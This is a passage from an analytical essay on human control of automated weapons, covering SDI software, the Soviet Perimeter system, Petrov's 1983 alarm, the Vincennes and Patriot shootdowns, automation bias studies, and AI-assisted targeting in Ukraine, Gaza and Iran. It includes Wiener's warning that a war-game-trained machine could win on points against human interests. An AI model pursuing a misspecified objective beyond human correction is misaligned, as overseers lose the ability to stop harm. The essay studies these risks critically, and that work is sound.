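Engineers can test a bridge with a few loads and trust it for the loads in between, because a small change in load has a small effect. In software, one wrong character can change everything the program does, so a few successful tests don't show that it will work in other cases. A program with only 50 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.1 quadrillion, and checking a million of them every second would take about 36 years. Programmers therefore never test everything, and they fix the remaining faults as the program fails in use.

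Nobody knew which missiles, decoys and jamming the Soviet Union would use against SDI, so nobody could specify exactly what its software had to do. A mathematical proof that the software met its specification would not help if the specification was wrong about the enemy. The only realistic test was a nuclear war, which would be over before anyone could fix a mistake. Parnas concluded that the United States could never trust the system enough to give up its own missiles, and that the Soviet Union would still have to assume that it might work.

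In a 1985 Scientific American article, *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, Herbert Lin also argued that reliable software for this purpose might be impossible to develop. Rycroft's *Star Wars* (1985) quotes the computer scientist Alan Borning, who wrote that confidence in complex systems requires "testing under conditions of actual use". Rycroft also reports an estimate by James Fletcher, who had led the original study of the defence, that adequate testing would take fifty million debugging runs. At one run a minute, day and night, that would take 95 years, although many computers could share the work.

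The programme had serious defenders. The Los Angeles Times' *Budget Limits ‘Star Wars,’ Pentagon Says* reports that Abrahamson told a Senate subcommittee of "genuine breakthroughs" in lasers and magnetic guns, and blamed Congress's budget cuts for delays elsewhere. Frederick Brooks, who had managed one of IBM's largest software projects, told the Senate in 1985 that he saw no reason why engineers could not build what SDI required. At a debate at MIT that autumn, Charles Seitz and Danny Cohen argued against Parnas and Weizenbaum that the critics were wrong to picture the defence as one enormous program. It could consist of many battle stations that worked almost independently, they said, so engineers could test each station by itself and one failure would not disable the rest.

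This was a good reply to the argument from size. It did much less to address the problem of the unknown enemy, since a thousand independent stations that shared a mistaken assumption about decoys would all make the same error. However, Parnas's standard is very demanding. No general has ever been tested in a nuclear war, and SAGE never faced a real attack, although it tracked real aircraft every day and its crews trained with simulated raids.

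Parnas and Weizenbaum argued on the same side at MIT, but if the software worked perfectly, only Weizenbaum would still object to letting it decide.

### Perimeter and its crew

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, because its planners feared that American missiles would kill the country's leaders before they could order a retaliatory strike. Outsiders know about the system mainly from retired officers and engineers, especially Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on it and later described it openly. David Hoffman drew on Yarynich's account in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Russia has never published the conditions for a launch, so the details of Perimeter are less certain than those of SAGE.

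In Hoffman's account, the system stayed dormant in peacetime. Leaders who believed that an attack might be coming could activate it, which gave provisional permission to launch. If sensors of light, radiation and ground shock then registered nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and communications with the high command were dead, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deeply buried bunker. They could launch rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As these rockets flew across the country, they would broadcast the launch order to the nuclear missiles below. The Soviet military tested the system in November 1984 and put it on duty early in 1985.

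Designers also considered a version without the officers, in which the sensors alone would trigger the launch. The military leadership reportedly rejected it as too dangerous. Former Soviet officials disagreed in interviews about how automatic the finished system was, but Yarynich was emphatic that the crew remained.

That crew may have had little room to decide. They would sit underground with no view of events, and they had trained to launch. If the signals indicated that explosions had occurred and that Moscow was silent, they would have little evidence to the contrary. Unlike the officer who judged the Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983 to be false, they would have no superior left to call. Still, they could refuse, and the leadership evidently valued this, since it chose to include a crew even though a fully automatic system would have been more certain to retaliate.

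Yarynich defended Perimeter as a safeguard against haste because it gave leaders more time to decide whether to launch. A leader warned of incoming missiles has a few minutes to launch before they land, and the warning may be wrong. With Perimeter active, the leader can wait, knowing that retaliation will follow if the attack is real. The argument works only if leaders trust the system enough to wait, and there is no public evidence of what they would have done. Secrecy also deprived the Soviet Union of much of the benefit, since a threat of certain retaliation cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it.

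### Which systems fit the argument?

| System | Who or what judged that there was a target | Last person able to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Operators, after automatic checks | The pilot, or the officer who committed a missile |
| Igloo White | Analysts reading sensor signals | The aircrew, usually without seeing the target |
| Boost-phase defence, never built | A computer, if time ran out | Whoever switched the system on |
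| Perimeter | Sensors, once leaders had activated it | The bunker crew |

SAGE is evidence against the intent claim. Its designers had money, computers and a frightening enemy, but they still specified in writing that people should identify aircraft and commit weapons. Perimeter is weaker evidence against the claim, because the evidence for the rejected automatic version is testimony from years later.

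Boost-phase defence supports the intent claim better than anything from the Second World War. DARPA's planners and the witnesses at the hearing both contemplated a machine that would begin an engagement without human approval. Nobody built it, so the proposal is evidence of what planners were willing to consider but not of effects.

Igloo White is the strongest case for the claim that Cold War systems in effect took over the decision to attack. It left people in every position of authority but deprived most of them of the means to judge. Its organisation chart would have looked much like SAGE's, but it differed in what the last person in the chain knew and in how little anyone learned afterwards about what the bombs had hit.

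The claim about motive has the least support. The stated reason for SAGE and for an automatic missile defence was speed. Igloo White was meant to find hidden trucks, and Perimeter was meant for the possibility that the leadership had been killed. Only Cooper, in his remark to Biden, treated a commander's judgement as the problem.

Feedback also explains less about these Cold War systems than the historical argument suggests. SAGE used it to steer interceptors, much as wartime gun directors had used it to aim guns. But a computer that classifies a flash of heat as the start of a nuclear attack does not work this way, because it has no error to measure and no second attempt in which to correct one.

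## What do false alarms and mistaken shootdowns show?

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer classified sunlight on clouds as the launch of American missiles, and the officer on duty judged the warning false. In July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner they believed was diving towards them, while the ship's computer recorded it climbing. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile crews fired at two friendly aircraft they mistook for missiles. In each case somebody could have refused to act, but the cases differ in what that person knew and how far the rules and training allowed for doubt.

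### The satellite alarm of 1983

Stanislav Petrov, a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel, was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a secret command centre near Moscow. Korducki (2025) explains in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* that a computer there searched satellite data for launches from American missile fields, to give Soviet leaders a few more minutes to decide how to respond. According to WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017), a Soviet jet had just shot down a Korean airliner, and hardliners in the Kremlin increasingly expected an American attack.

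Most of what is known about that night comes from interviews Petrov gave years later. They give roughly this sequence:

1. On the evening of 25 September, Petrov begins a 12-hour shift. (Korducki dates this a day later, but BBC News' *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) puts the alarm in the early hours of the 26th.)
2. Shortly after midnight, the computer reports one missile launch and then four more.
3. Petrov's instructions are to report launches to his superiors. While he juggles phones and an intercom, another officer shouts at him to stay calm and do his job.
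4. Petrov decides that the alarm is false and does not report an attack.
5. Minutes later, no missile has landed.

The satellite had detected real light, so the error was mainly in classifying it. RFE/RL reports that sunlight was reflecting off cloud tops and that the program meant to filter out such reflections failed. Petrov could not see this from his desk. In a press article held by the National Security Archive, he speaks of "a funny feeling in my gut". He also reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

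Petrov's case supports keeping people in such systems. He used knowledge of what a sensible attack would look like, which nobody had programmed into the computer. This is close to what Fitts and his fellow psychologists called judgement in 1951.

Petrov's decision is still only one case, and his reasoning would also have led him to dismiss five missiles that someone had really launched, perhaps by accident. He had no authority to retaliate, so nobody knows whether a report from him would have led to war. Another officer might well have followed the instructions. Petrov later said that he was the only one on his team with a civilian education, and that the army had taught his colleagues to obey orders. His superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him over his paperwork, which gave other officers little encouragement to act as he had.

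### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combination of radar, computers and missiles that could track many aircraft and ships at once. In the summer of 1988 the ship was in the Persian Gulf, where the US Navy was protecting tankers during the Iran-Iraq War. The best source on what happened is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, could compare the crew's testimony with data tapes from the ship's computers.

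On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired at the Vincennes's helicopter, and the ship began shelling them at 06:43 GMT. The airliner took off four minutes later.

| GMT | In the ship's control room | On the tapes |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Iran Air 655 leaves Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters also use, 27 minutes late. An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy". | 47 nautical miles away |
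| 06:50 | The identification supervisor sees a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters and announces a possible F-14. | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, civilian code only |
| 06:51 | The Vincennes tells the admiral commanding the task force, aboard a ship in Bahrain, that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. An officer calls out that it may be a commercial flight, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge this. | 29 miles, 7,000 feet |
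| 06:52 | The aircraft passes 20 miles. Captain Will Rogers holds fire while warnings continue by radio. | About 10,000 feet |
| 06:53 | An operator begins to report that the aircraft is descending. | 16 to 14 miles, 11,230 to 12,000 feet |
| 06:54 | Rogers turns the firing key. Two missiles hit the airliner and kill all 290 people aboard. | Hit at 8 miles, 13,500 feet |

The radar was accurate throughout. The false identification came from a separate device that sends a coded radio signal to an aircraft and displays the reply. Its user had to set the distance from which it would accept replies, and the setting did not follow the aircraft as it moved. This poor design made the supervisor's mistake easy to make. The supervisor selected the airliner as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds, so the device kept accepting replies from Bandar Abbas after the airliner had left.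 Fogarty concluded that the military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground there, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The main computer never attached the code to the airliner.

According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the airline timetable but missed the flight, partly because the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was late.

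The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The ship's large screens could not show altitude, so operators had to read it as a number on a small display and compare it with earlier readings from memory. The petty officer who reported the descent most insistently had the correct, rising figures on his console. Two navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new data to fit it. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have confused altitude with distance, which was falling. The captain's chief adviser on air defence could have checked the altitude at a glance on his own console, but he trusted his colleagues. He told the investigators, "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people."

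In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) suggest another cause. The computer first numbered the airliner's track 4474, then automatically changed the number to 4131, and 4474 passed to an American naval aircraft. Anyone who called up the old number would have seen data about the wrong plane. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the data link between ships, but his timeline shows that one operator called up track 4474 for five seconds at 06:52 and got an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Members of the crew gave the airliner's speed as about 445 knots, when it was never much above 380. The similar speeds may be a coincidence, and the wrong track cannot explain the altitude of 7,800 feet that several of the crew remembered, since the other aircraft was at 11,900 feet. Fogarty traced one of these recollections to the airliner's height as it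 fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

The Vincennes case supports the claim that people are fallible. The ship's computer had the aircraft's correct altitude and identification code, but trained crew members reported incorrect ones. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer alone.

A computer would not necessarily have spared the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his endorsement of the report that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that nobody had ever advertised it as able to. From the correct altitude, Rogers would have known that the aircraft was climbing, but not that it was an airliner. It would still have been unidentified, had come from a military airfield, had not responded to warnings, and was flying straight at a ship in the middle of a gun battle. Crowe thought the false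 report of a descent was unlikely to have been decisive, but General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought it "may have been pivotal". If Crowe was right, a machine that followed the same rules might have fired too.

Those rules had changed after an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles in May 1987 and killed 37 sailors. Commanders no longer had to wait for an attacker to shoot first. Experience also encouraged the crew to expect a fighter. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners, although more than a thousand commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week. Fogarty judged the crew's training adequate, although the Vincennes had deployed early and missed two exercises designed for the region, and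 one officer in the air-defence team had not finished qualifying for his post.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had no Aegis system, but its captain correctly decided that the same aircraft was no threat. It would not pass close to his ship, it gave off no fighter radar signals, and he doubted that an F-14 could do much damage to a ship. Two of his crew thought it was an airliner. His decision was easier than Rogers's, since the aircraft was not heading for him and he was not fighting gunboats.

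Fogarty and Crowe were American officers assessing an American ship, and they found no one on board culpable and blamed Iran for letting the flight take off. But their remedies are evidence of what planners wanted. Although people had overridden a correct computer, the officers asked for better displays and training and a study of combat stress, and neither proposed giving the decision to the computer.

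### Two Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based air-defence missile system. In Iraq in 2003, its task was to destroy ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters. Its crews faced nearly the opposite problem from the Vincennes crew, because this time the software misidentified the target.

The fullest account of the first shootdown is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a board of inquiry. It gives this sequence for 22 March:

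1. Before take-off, ground crew check the Tornado's transponder, which answers coded radio questions to show that the aircraft is friendly. It works.
2. During the flight the transponder fails, probably through a loss of power that triggers no warning in the cockpit. The navigator checks the switches at the right times and finds nothing wrong.
3. At 23:48 GMT, the pilot has begun to descend towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew sees a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
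4. The crew sends the coded question and gets no answer. They have about one minute to decide.
5. They fire. The missile hits the Tornado at 17,938 feet and kills both men aboard.

The radar had tracked a real object, but the software classified it as a missile because its criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and a descending Tornado fit them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The battery also lacked one of the two sets of codes it could have used to query the aircraft. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about what else was flying nearby.

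The army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on recognising threats in general and neglected false alarms. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if the crew had waited. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports US Central Command's conclusion that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. That is probably correct, and it means the people in the loop provided almost no independent check.

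Much less has been made public about the second shootdown. On 2 April, Patriots brought down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries had mistaken his aircraft for an Iraqi missile, and soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The published summary explained neither the misidentification nor the violations. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that the findings took more than 20 months to appear. Earlier that year, Riggs (2004) had asked in the television investigation *Blue On Blue* whether chronic faults in the Patriot contributed. The summary did not settle that question either.

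| | Petrov, 1983 | Vincennes, 1988 | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Detected reflected sunlight | Radar correct; stray military code | Radar tracked it; its transponder was silent | Unpublished |
| Classification | Software: missile launches | Crew: F-14 fighter | Software: anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile |
| Interface | Little evidence | No altitude on large screens; distance setting stayed put | Missile symbol, with little view of other aircraft | Unpublished |
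| Training | To obey and report | Two regional exercises missed | To trust the system and engage early | Unpublished |
| Rules | Report any launch | No need to wait for an attack | Self-defence allowed | Soldiers broke launch procedures |
| Human judgement | Rejected a wrong classification | Replaced correct data with wrong data | Accepted a wrong classification | Unpublished |

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined both shootdowns. It found that the Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", which would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to this war. In 30 days, the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions.

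These numbers make trusting the software dangerous even if it rarely errs. If it mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 flights would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that fired at every missile symbol would be firing at its own side about three times in ten. The same software would be much safer to trust with hundreds of incoming missiles and few friendly aircraft.

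The board's solution was "more operator involvement and control", with new software, displays and training to support it. Board member Robert Everett had defended the operators' role in SAGE in 1957.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice from a machine, from errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not point it out. The Tornado case looks like an error of commission, although the operators had so little other information that even a sceptical one might have fired. The Vincennes case is mostly not an example of automation bias, because the crew trusted one another over the computer.

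Accidents cannot show how strong the bias is, because nobody knows what the same crew would have done without the machine. In an experiment reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor the instruments of a simulated aircraft. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the instruments. When the aid did not report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

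Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested something closer to a weapons decision. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall whether one of them was an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile. Most changed their minds when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent. The participants were not soldiers, and they could not look at the image again.

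People who know about automation bias are still susceptible to it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using artificial intelligence. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, but the researchers put errors into one group's advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73.3 per cent and the other 84.9 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The comparison group had good advice instead of none, so the trial measures the harm done by wrong advice and does not show that the doctors would have done better alone.

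### The tasks that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers who try to remove unreliable people make the operator's remaining work harder. They automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge gave several reasons why people do this badly. Two of them match the warnings of Fitts and his colleagues about inattentive monitors and operators who have not followed events. Bainbridge added that people can watch a display closely for about half an hour at most when very little happens on it. Skills also fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again at the controls. Designers often install a computer because it can decide faster or weigh more information than a person can,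 so the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

The most reliable systems may therefore need the most operator training. Operators get regular practice at handling failures when a machine fails once a week, but if it fails once in ten years, they may meet their first failure in combat.

Bainbridge's account of automation fits the Patriot crew well. The software handled routine tracking and classification, which left the crew to notice the rare false alarm, a task their training had largely neglected. The account also fits Petrov's position, although he correctly judged his alarm to be false. Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, where an unsure operator can often shut the process down safely. A Patriot crew has no option that is always safe, because holding fire may kill them if the missile is real.

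### Did air defence make the operator's role minimal?

Bode and Watts extend this argument to a class of weapons. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems that at least 60 states have operated, and traced how engineers upgraded them from the 1970s onwards. They also studied five accidents in detail: the Vincennes shootdown, the two Patriot shootdowns, and the destruction of Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and of Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 over Tehran in 2020.

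They conclude that a long series of small upgrades turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors. The job became both minimal and "impossibly complex". Operators have little to do for most of a shift, then have to work out almost immediately whether a complicated machine has made a mistake. Several short-range systems in the catalogue can reportedly go from detecting a target to firing in about six seconds.

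Bode and Watts also argue that air defence systems set a precedent. By operating them for decades, armed forces came to treat a reduced human role as normal, although no government announced that a few seconds of supervision is enough. Diplomats negotiating limits on autonomous weapons tend to regard air defence as unproblematic, so the practice may weaken the standard for human control before they have agreed on one.

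The Patriot fits this account best. The Vincennes fits only half of it, because its crew's job was complex but hardly minimal. They chose the targets, asked the coded questions, labeled the aircraft and argued over the intercom, and they made their mistakes in that work. A minimal role can also have causes other than automation. On the English coast in 1944, Hill's rules meant that gunners did not have to judge each flying bomb separately.

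Bode and Watts acknowledge that the catalogue is limited because it relies on public sources, including manufacturers' advertising, and records what systems can do. How crews use them depends on rules of engagement, which are often secret and change with the situation. A gun that can fire automatically may spend most of its service in manual mode.

The claim about a precedent is harder to test, since an unspoken norm leaves few documents. Some evidence against it is that an official body, the Defense Science Board, reviewed a largely automatic system and asked for more human control. Bode and Watts would call this a tactical change, because in their view experts' warnings have altered some operating practices without making armed forces reconsider whether to keep automating. The board's report partly supports their view, since the board accepted that defending against a heavy missile attack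 would still require the automatic design.

### Can training and redesign restore control?

Many of the faults in these accidents had simple remedies. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the coded-question device follow the selected aircraft. After the loss of the Tornado, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command asked for a cockpit warning whenever a transponder fails, and for a check with a control authority after every take-off. Training can also help. Entin and Serfaty (1999), in *Adaptive Team Coordination*, found that naval teams in a simulated control room performed better after practising coordination under stress than they had before, and better than teams without this training.

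Bode and Watts accept that training is necessary but call it no "panacea". The experiment with doctors partly supports them, since a course on artificial intelligence did not protect the participants from bad advice. So does an accident in December 2024, when the USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 during operations against the Houthis in Yemen. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that many problems, some of them systemic, contributed to this and to a near miss with another aircraft. The navy had had 36 years to learn from the Vincennes, but one accident cannot show that the reforms failed, because nobody can count the aircraft that better displays and training may have saved since.

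This difficulty affects all the evidence from accidents. Bode and Watts chose cases where something had gone wrong, partly because investigations of failures reveal what operators were doing. Such cases can show how control breaks down but not how often it does. In the month before the Vincennes fired, crews in the Gulf made 150 radio challenges without shooting anyone down, and none of these led to a long report. Petrov's case is selected in the opposite way, because he became famous for doubts that proved correct. An officer who dismissed a real alarm during an exercise would have remained unknown.

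A fair test would need a record of every alarm, including the false ones that operators caught, and of how automated the system was at the time. Armed forces rarely publish such records. Even with good figures, the answer would depend on what the mistakes are compared with. The Patriots in Iraq mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 friendly missions, a tiny proportion. But they engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the same period, so friendly aircraft made up nearly one in five of these eleven targets.

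## Does fast combat leave time for a human decision?

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and a faster missile would leave a crew less. Supporters of automated weapons build a general argument on cases like this:

1. Some attacks unfold faster than people can decide.
2. The side that decides more slowly loses.
3. Therefore machines must make the engagement decision.

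Common Dreams (2020) reports that American strategists think battles that once lasted days or weeks could end in hours or even minutes, with more sensor data than people can follow. Some writers call this "hyperwar". According to *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, human decisions might be almost absent from Boyd's decision cycle in such a war.

### Three time budgets

Suppose an anti-ship missile skims the sea at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and the ship's radar first detects it 25 kilometres away. It will arrive in 25,000 / 300 ≈ 83 seconds, but the crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. Assume that the ship needs 5 seconds to confirm the detection and 10 to establish a steady track, that the captain wants to hit the missile at least 6 kilometres out, and that an interceptor averages 600 metres per second. The second column repeats the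 calculation for a missile three times as fast.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| First sight to impact | 83 s | 28 s |
| Confirm the detection | −5 s | −5 s |
| Track | −10 s | −10 s |
| Interceptor flies 6 km | −10 s | −10 s |
| Missile's last 6 km, which the captain wants to keep in reserve | −20 s | −7 s |
| Left for a decision | 38 s | −4 s |

The figures are illustrative, but the pattern does not depend on them. Thirty-eight seconds is enough to approve a shot at a target the crew was expecting, but hardly enough to investigate a doubt. If the captain wants time to see whether the first interceptor missed and to launch another, only about 16 seconds remain for the decision. Against the faster missile, time runs out before anyone can begin to decide. Removing the officer from the decision would not be enough, because the ship would also have to detect and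 track the missile faster.

Detection range matters as much as speed. If a radar aircraft detects a missile at 50 kilometres instead of 25, the officer has about 122 seconds against the slower missile and 24 against the faster one. A navy can therefore gain decision time by placing sensors farther out, as the American air force did for SAGE.

A planned strike on a building leaves more time for a human decision than fast combat does. The US military takes 72 hours to plan and coordinate the aircraft and crews for such a strike, according to *Beyond Targeting*, a Georgetown University study (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). An hour spent checking who currently uses the building would take 1.4 per cent of that time, and the building will not move. Some targets fall between these extremes, such as a missile launcher that may drive away or a meeting that may end.

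The premise that some attacks happen too fast for people to respond therefore holds for the ship but not for the building. Even for the ship, the conclusion follows only if nobody can make a useful decision beforehand. Patriot and Aegis have been able to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically since the 1980s, but only when operators activate that mode. Whoever activates it decides in advance to engage every object that meets the system's criteria while the mode is on.

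### Adams, Wiener and Samuel

In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, an article in the US Army War College's journal, Adams (2001) forecast that weapons would become too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct. Adams argued that war was leaving "human space", the battlefield that human senses can take in. Crews of ships and planes already fired at enemies they saw only as images on a radar screen, and Adams saw the Phalanx gun as a further step in that direction. Adams also cited the goals that a US Senate committee had set in 2000, which were for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be uncrewed within ten years and a third of ground combat vehicles within fifteen.

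The American services missed both goals. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, points out that analysts predicted in the 1960s that human performance would matter much less in air combat. Such forecasts have often been wrong about timing, but Adams may still have been right about the direction of change.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, had drawn a warning from the same fact about speed. He wrote that people may be able to understand any machine they build, but perhaps only long after it has finished its task, when their criticism is no longer useful. Similarly, a driver may see the danger but hit the wall before the car stops.

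Wiener put this in terms of feedback. A supervisor who corrects a machine is closing a loop, and needs timely information as well as the power to intervene. He compared this to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may work perfectly but who cannot stand without signals about the body's position. An officer on the loop has the same problem if the stop button works but the display lags behind the weapon.

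Wiener expected learning machines to help program "push-button war". Nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, so they would learn from war games. If the scoring of the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart". He concluded that people who cannot interfere once a machine has started had better be sure they have given it the right purpose.

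Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a draughts-playing program of the kind Wiener used as an example. Wiener said that these programs could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice, and so escaped their makers' full control. Samuel replied in Science that September. As quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He did not soften this view later. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's he referred to Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

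Samuel's point about will is a good answer to the fear that a machine will rebel, and it helps settle who is responsible, since it leads back to the people who wrote the rules. But Wiener's argument about time does not depend on the machine having a will. One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The factory can do exactly what its programmer specified and still bankrupt its owner by making unsaleable bottles for six months before the owner notices.

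The speed of a weapon therefore supports opposite conclusions. If a weapon acts in two seconds and a person needs thirty, one can infer that the person has to go or that the weapon must not act alone. Choosing between them requires a comparison of two kinds of loss. Let *p* be the probability that an approaching object is a real attack, *L* the lives lost if nobody stops a real attack, and *M* the lives lost if the weapon fires at something harmless. Counting only lives, firing is better than holding fire when

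*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *M*.

If *L* is 37, as on the USS Stark, a ship that might be shooting at a two-man jet like the Tornado should fire once *p* exceeds 5 per cent. If it might be shooting at an airliner with 290 people aboard, *p* has to exceed 89 per cent. The calculation is crude and does not cover everything the law of war requires. But speed is not in the formula, and affects only how much evidence about *p* anyone can gather and whether a person has to set the threshold beforehand.

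### Drones that finish an attack alone

In Ukraine, drones complete some attacks without a pilot mainly because of jamming, not because human reactions are too slow. Valle (2026) reports in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that pilots still fly the drones by hand, while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch to the target.

In a typical design, the drone's pilot marks a vehicle on the video picture and the software stores what it looks like. In each new frame, the software measures the vehicle's distance from the centre and steers to reduce it. If a jammer then cuts the radio link, the drone keeps steering towards the vehicle. The system is a servomechanism with a camera, and it automates the same steps as the wartime gun drives did. A person has chosen the target, but after the link is cut the pilot can't stop the attack. A drone that loses its link 500 metres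 out and flies at 25 metres per second spends 20 seconds beyond anyone's control, even if an ambulance pulls up beside the target.

An analyst with Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment told 24 Канал, in *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), that Ukraine increasingly uses drones that can complete a mission after losing contact. Software that can recognise a tank after the link fails could also search for one that no pilot has marked. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy says in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) that drones can now select and engage a target "that was not predetermined". The software has then taken over identifying the target and, within the limits set at launch, choosing it. It may choose badly, and LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) discusses using dummy targets to deceive such guidance. Valle thinks full autonomy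 may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

Reports often use "autonomous" without saying what kind of autonomy they mean. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian adviser on electronic warfare, says in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* that jamming over Kyiv blocks Russian Shaheds that depend on satellite navigation or radio, while autonomous ones still hit the city. This description would fit both a drone that finds its own way to an address chosen by Russian planners and one that picks its own target.

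These drones give little support to the speed argument, because the pilot is fast enough and the only problem is that the signal fails to get through. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. The cable keeps the pilot in control until impact, but it adds weight, reduces range and can snag.

### Target lists in Gaza and Iran

Decision-support systems raise a different problem, because a person approves each attack but may have little time to decide. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that software called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli military denied that it used artificial intelligence to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database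 for cross-checking intelligence, and said that its rules required analysts to examine every target independently. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by the American air force officer Patricia Brennan, describes Lavender and another Israeli system, Gospel, as "AI-assisted targeting systems" that generate target recommendations.

If the reported figures are right, the enemy did not impose the 20-second limit. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Thirty analysts working eight hours a day could have spent 20 minutes on each name and finished in just over seven weeks.

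The same arithmetic applies to the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a descendant of Project Maven built by the company Palantir, to identify and rank targets. According to Brennan, they reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The first day's rate is one target every 86 seconds, almost exactly the time the slower missile gave the ship. But the two numbers mean different things:

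time per target = number of reviewers × time available / number of targets

One reviewer would have had 86 seconds for each target, whereas fifty working in parallel would have had 72 minutes for each. Planners could also have reviewed many targets months earlier. Adding reviewers allows more time to examine each building on a list, but it doesn't allow more time before a missile arrives.

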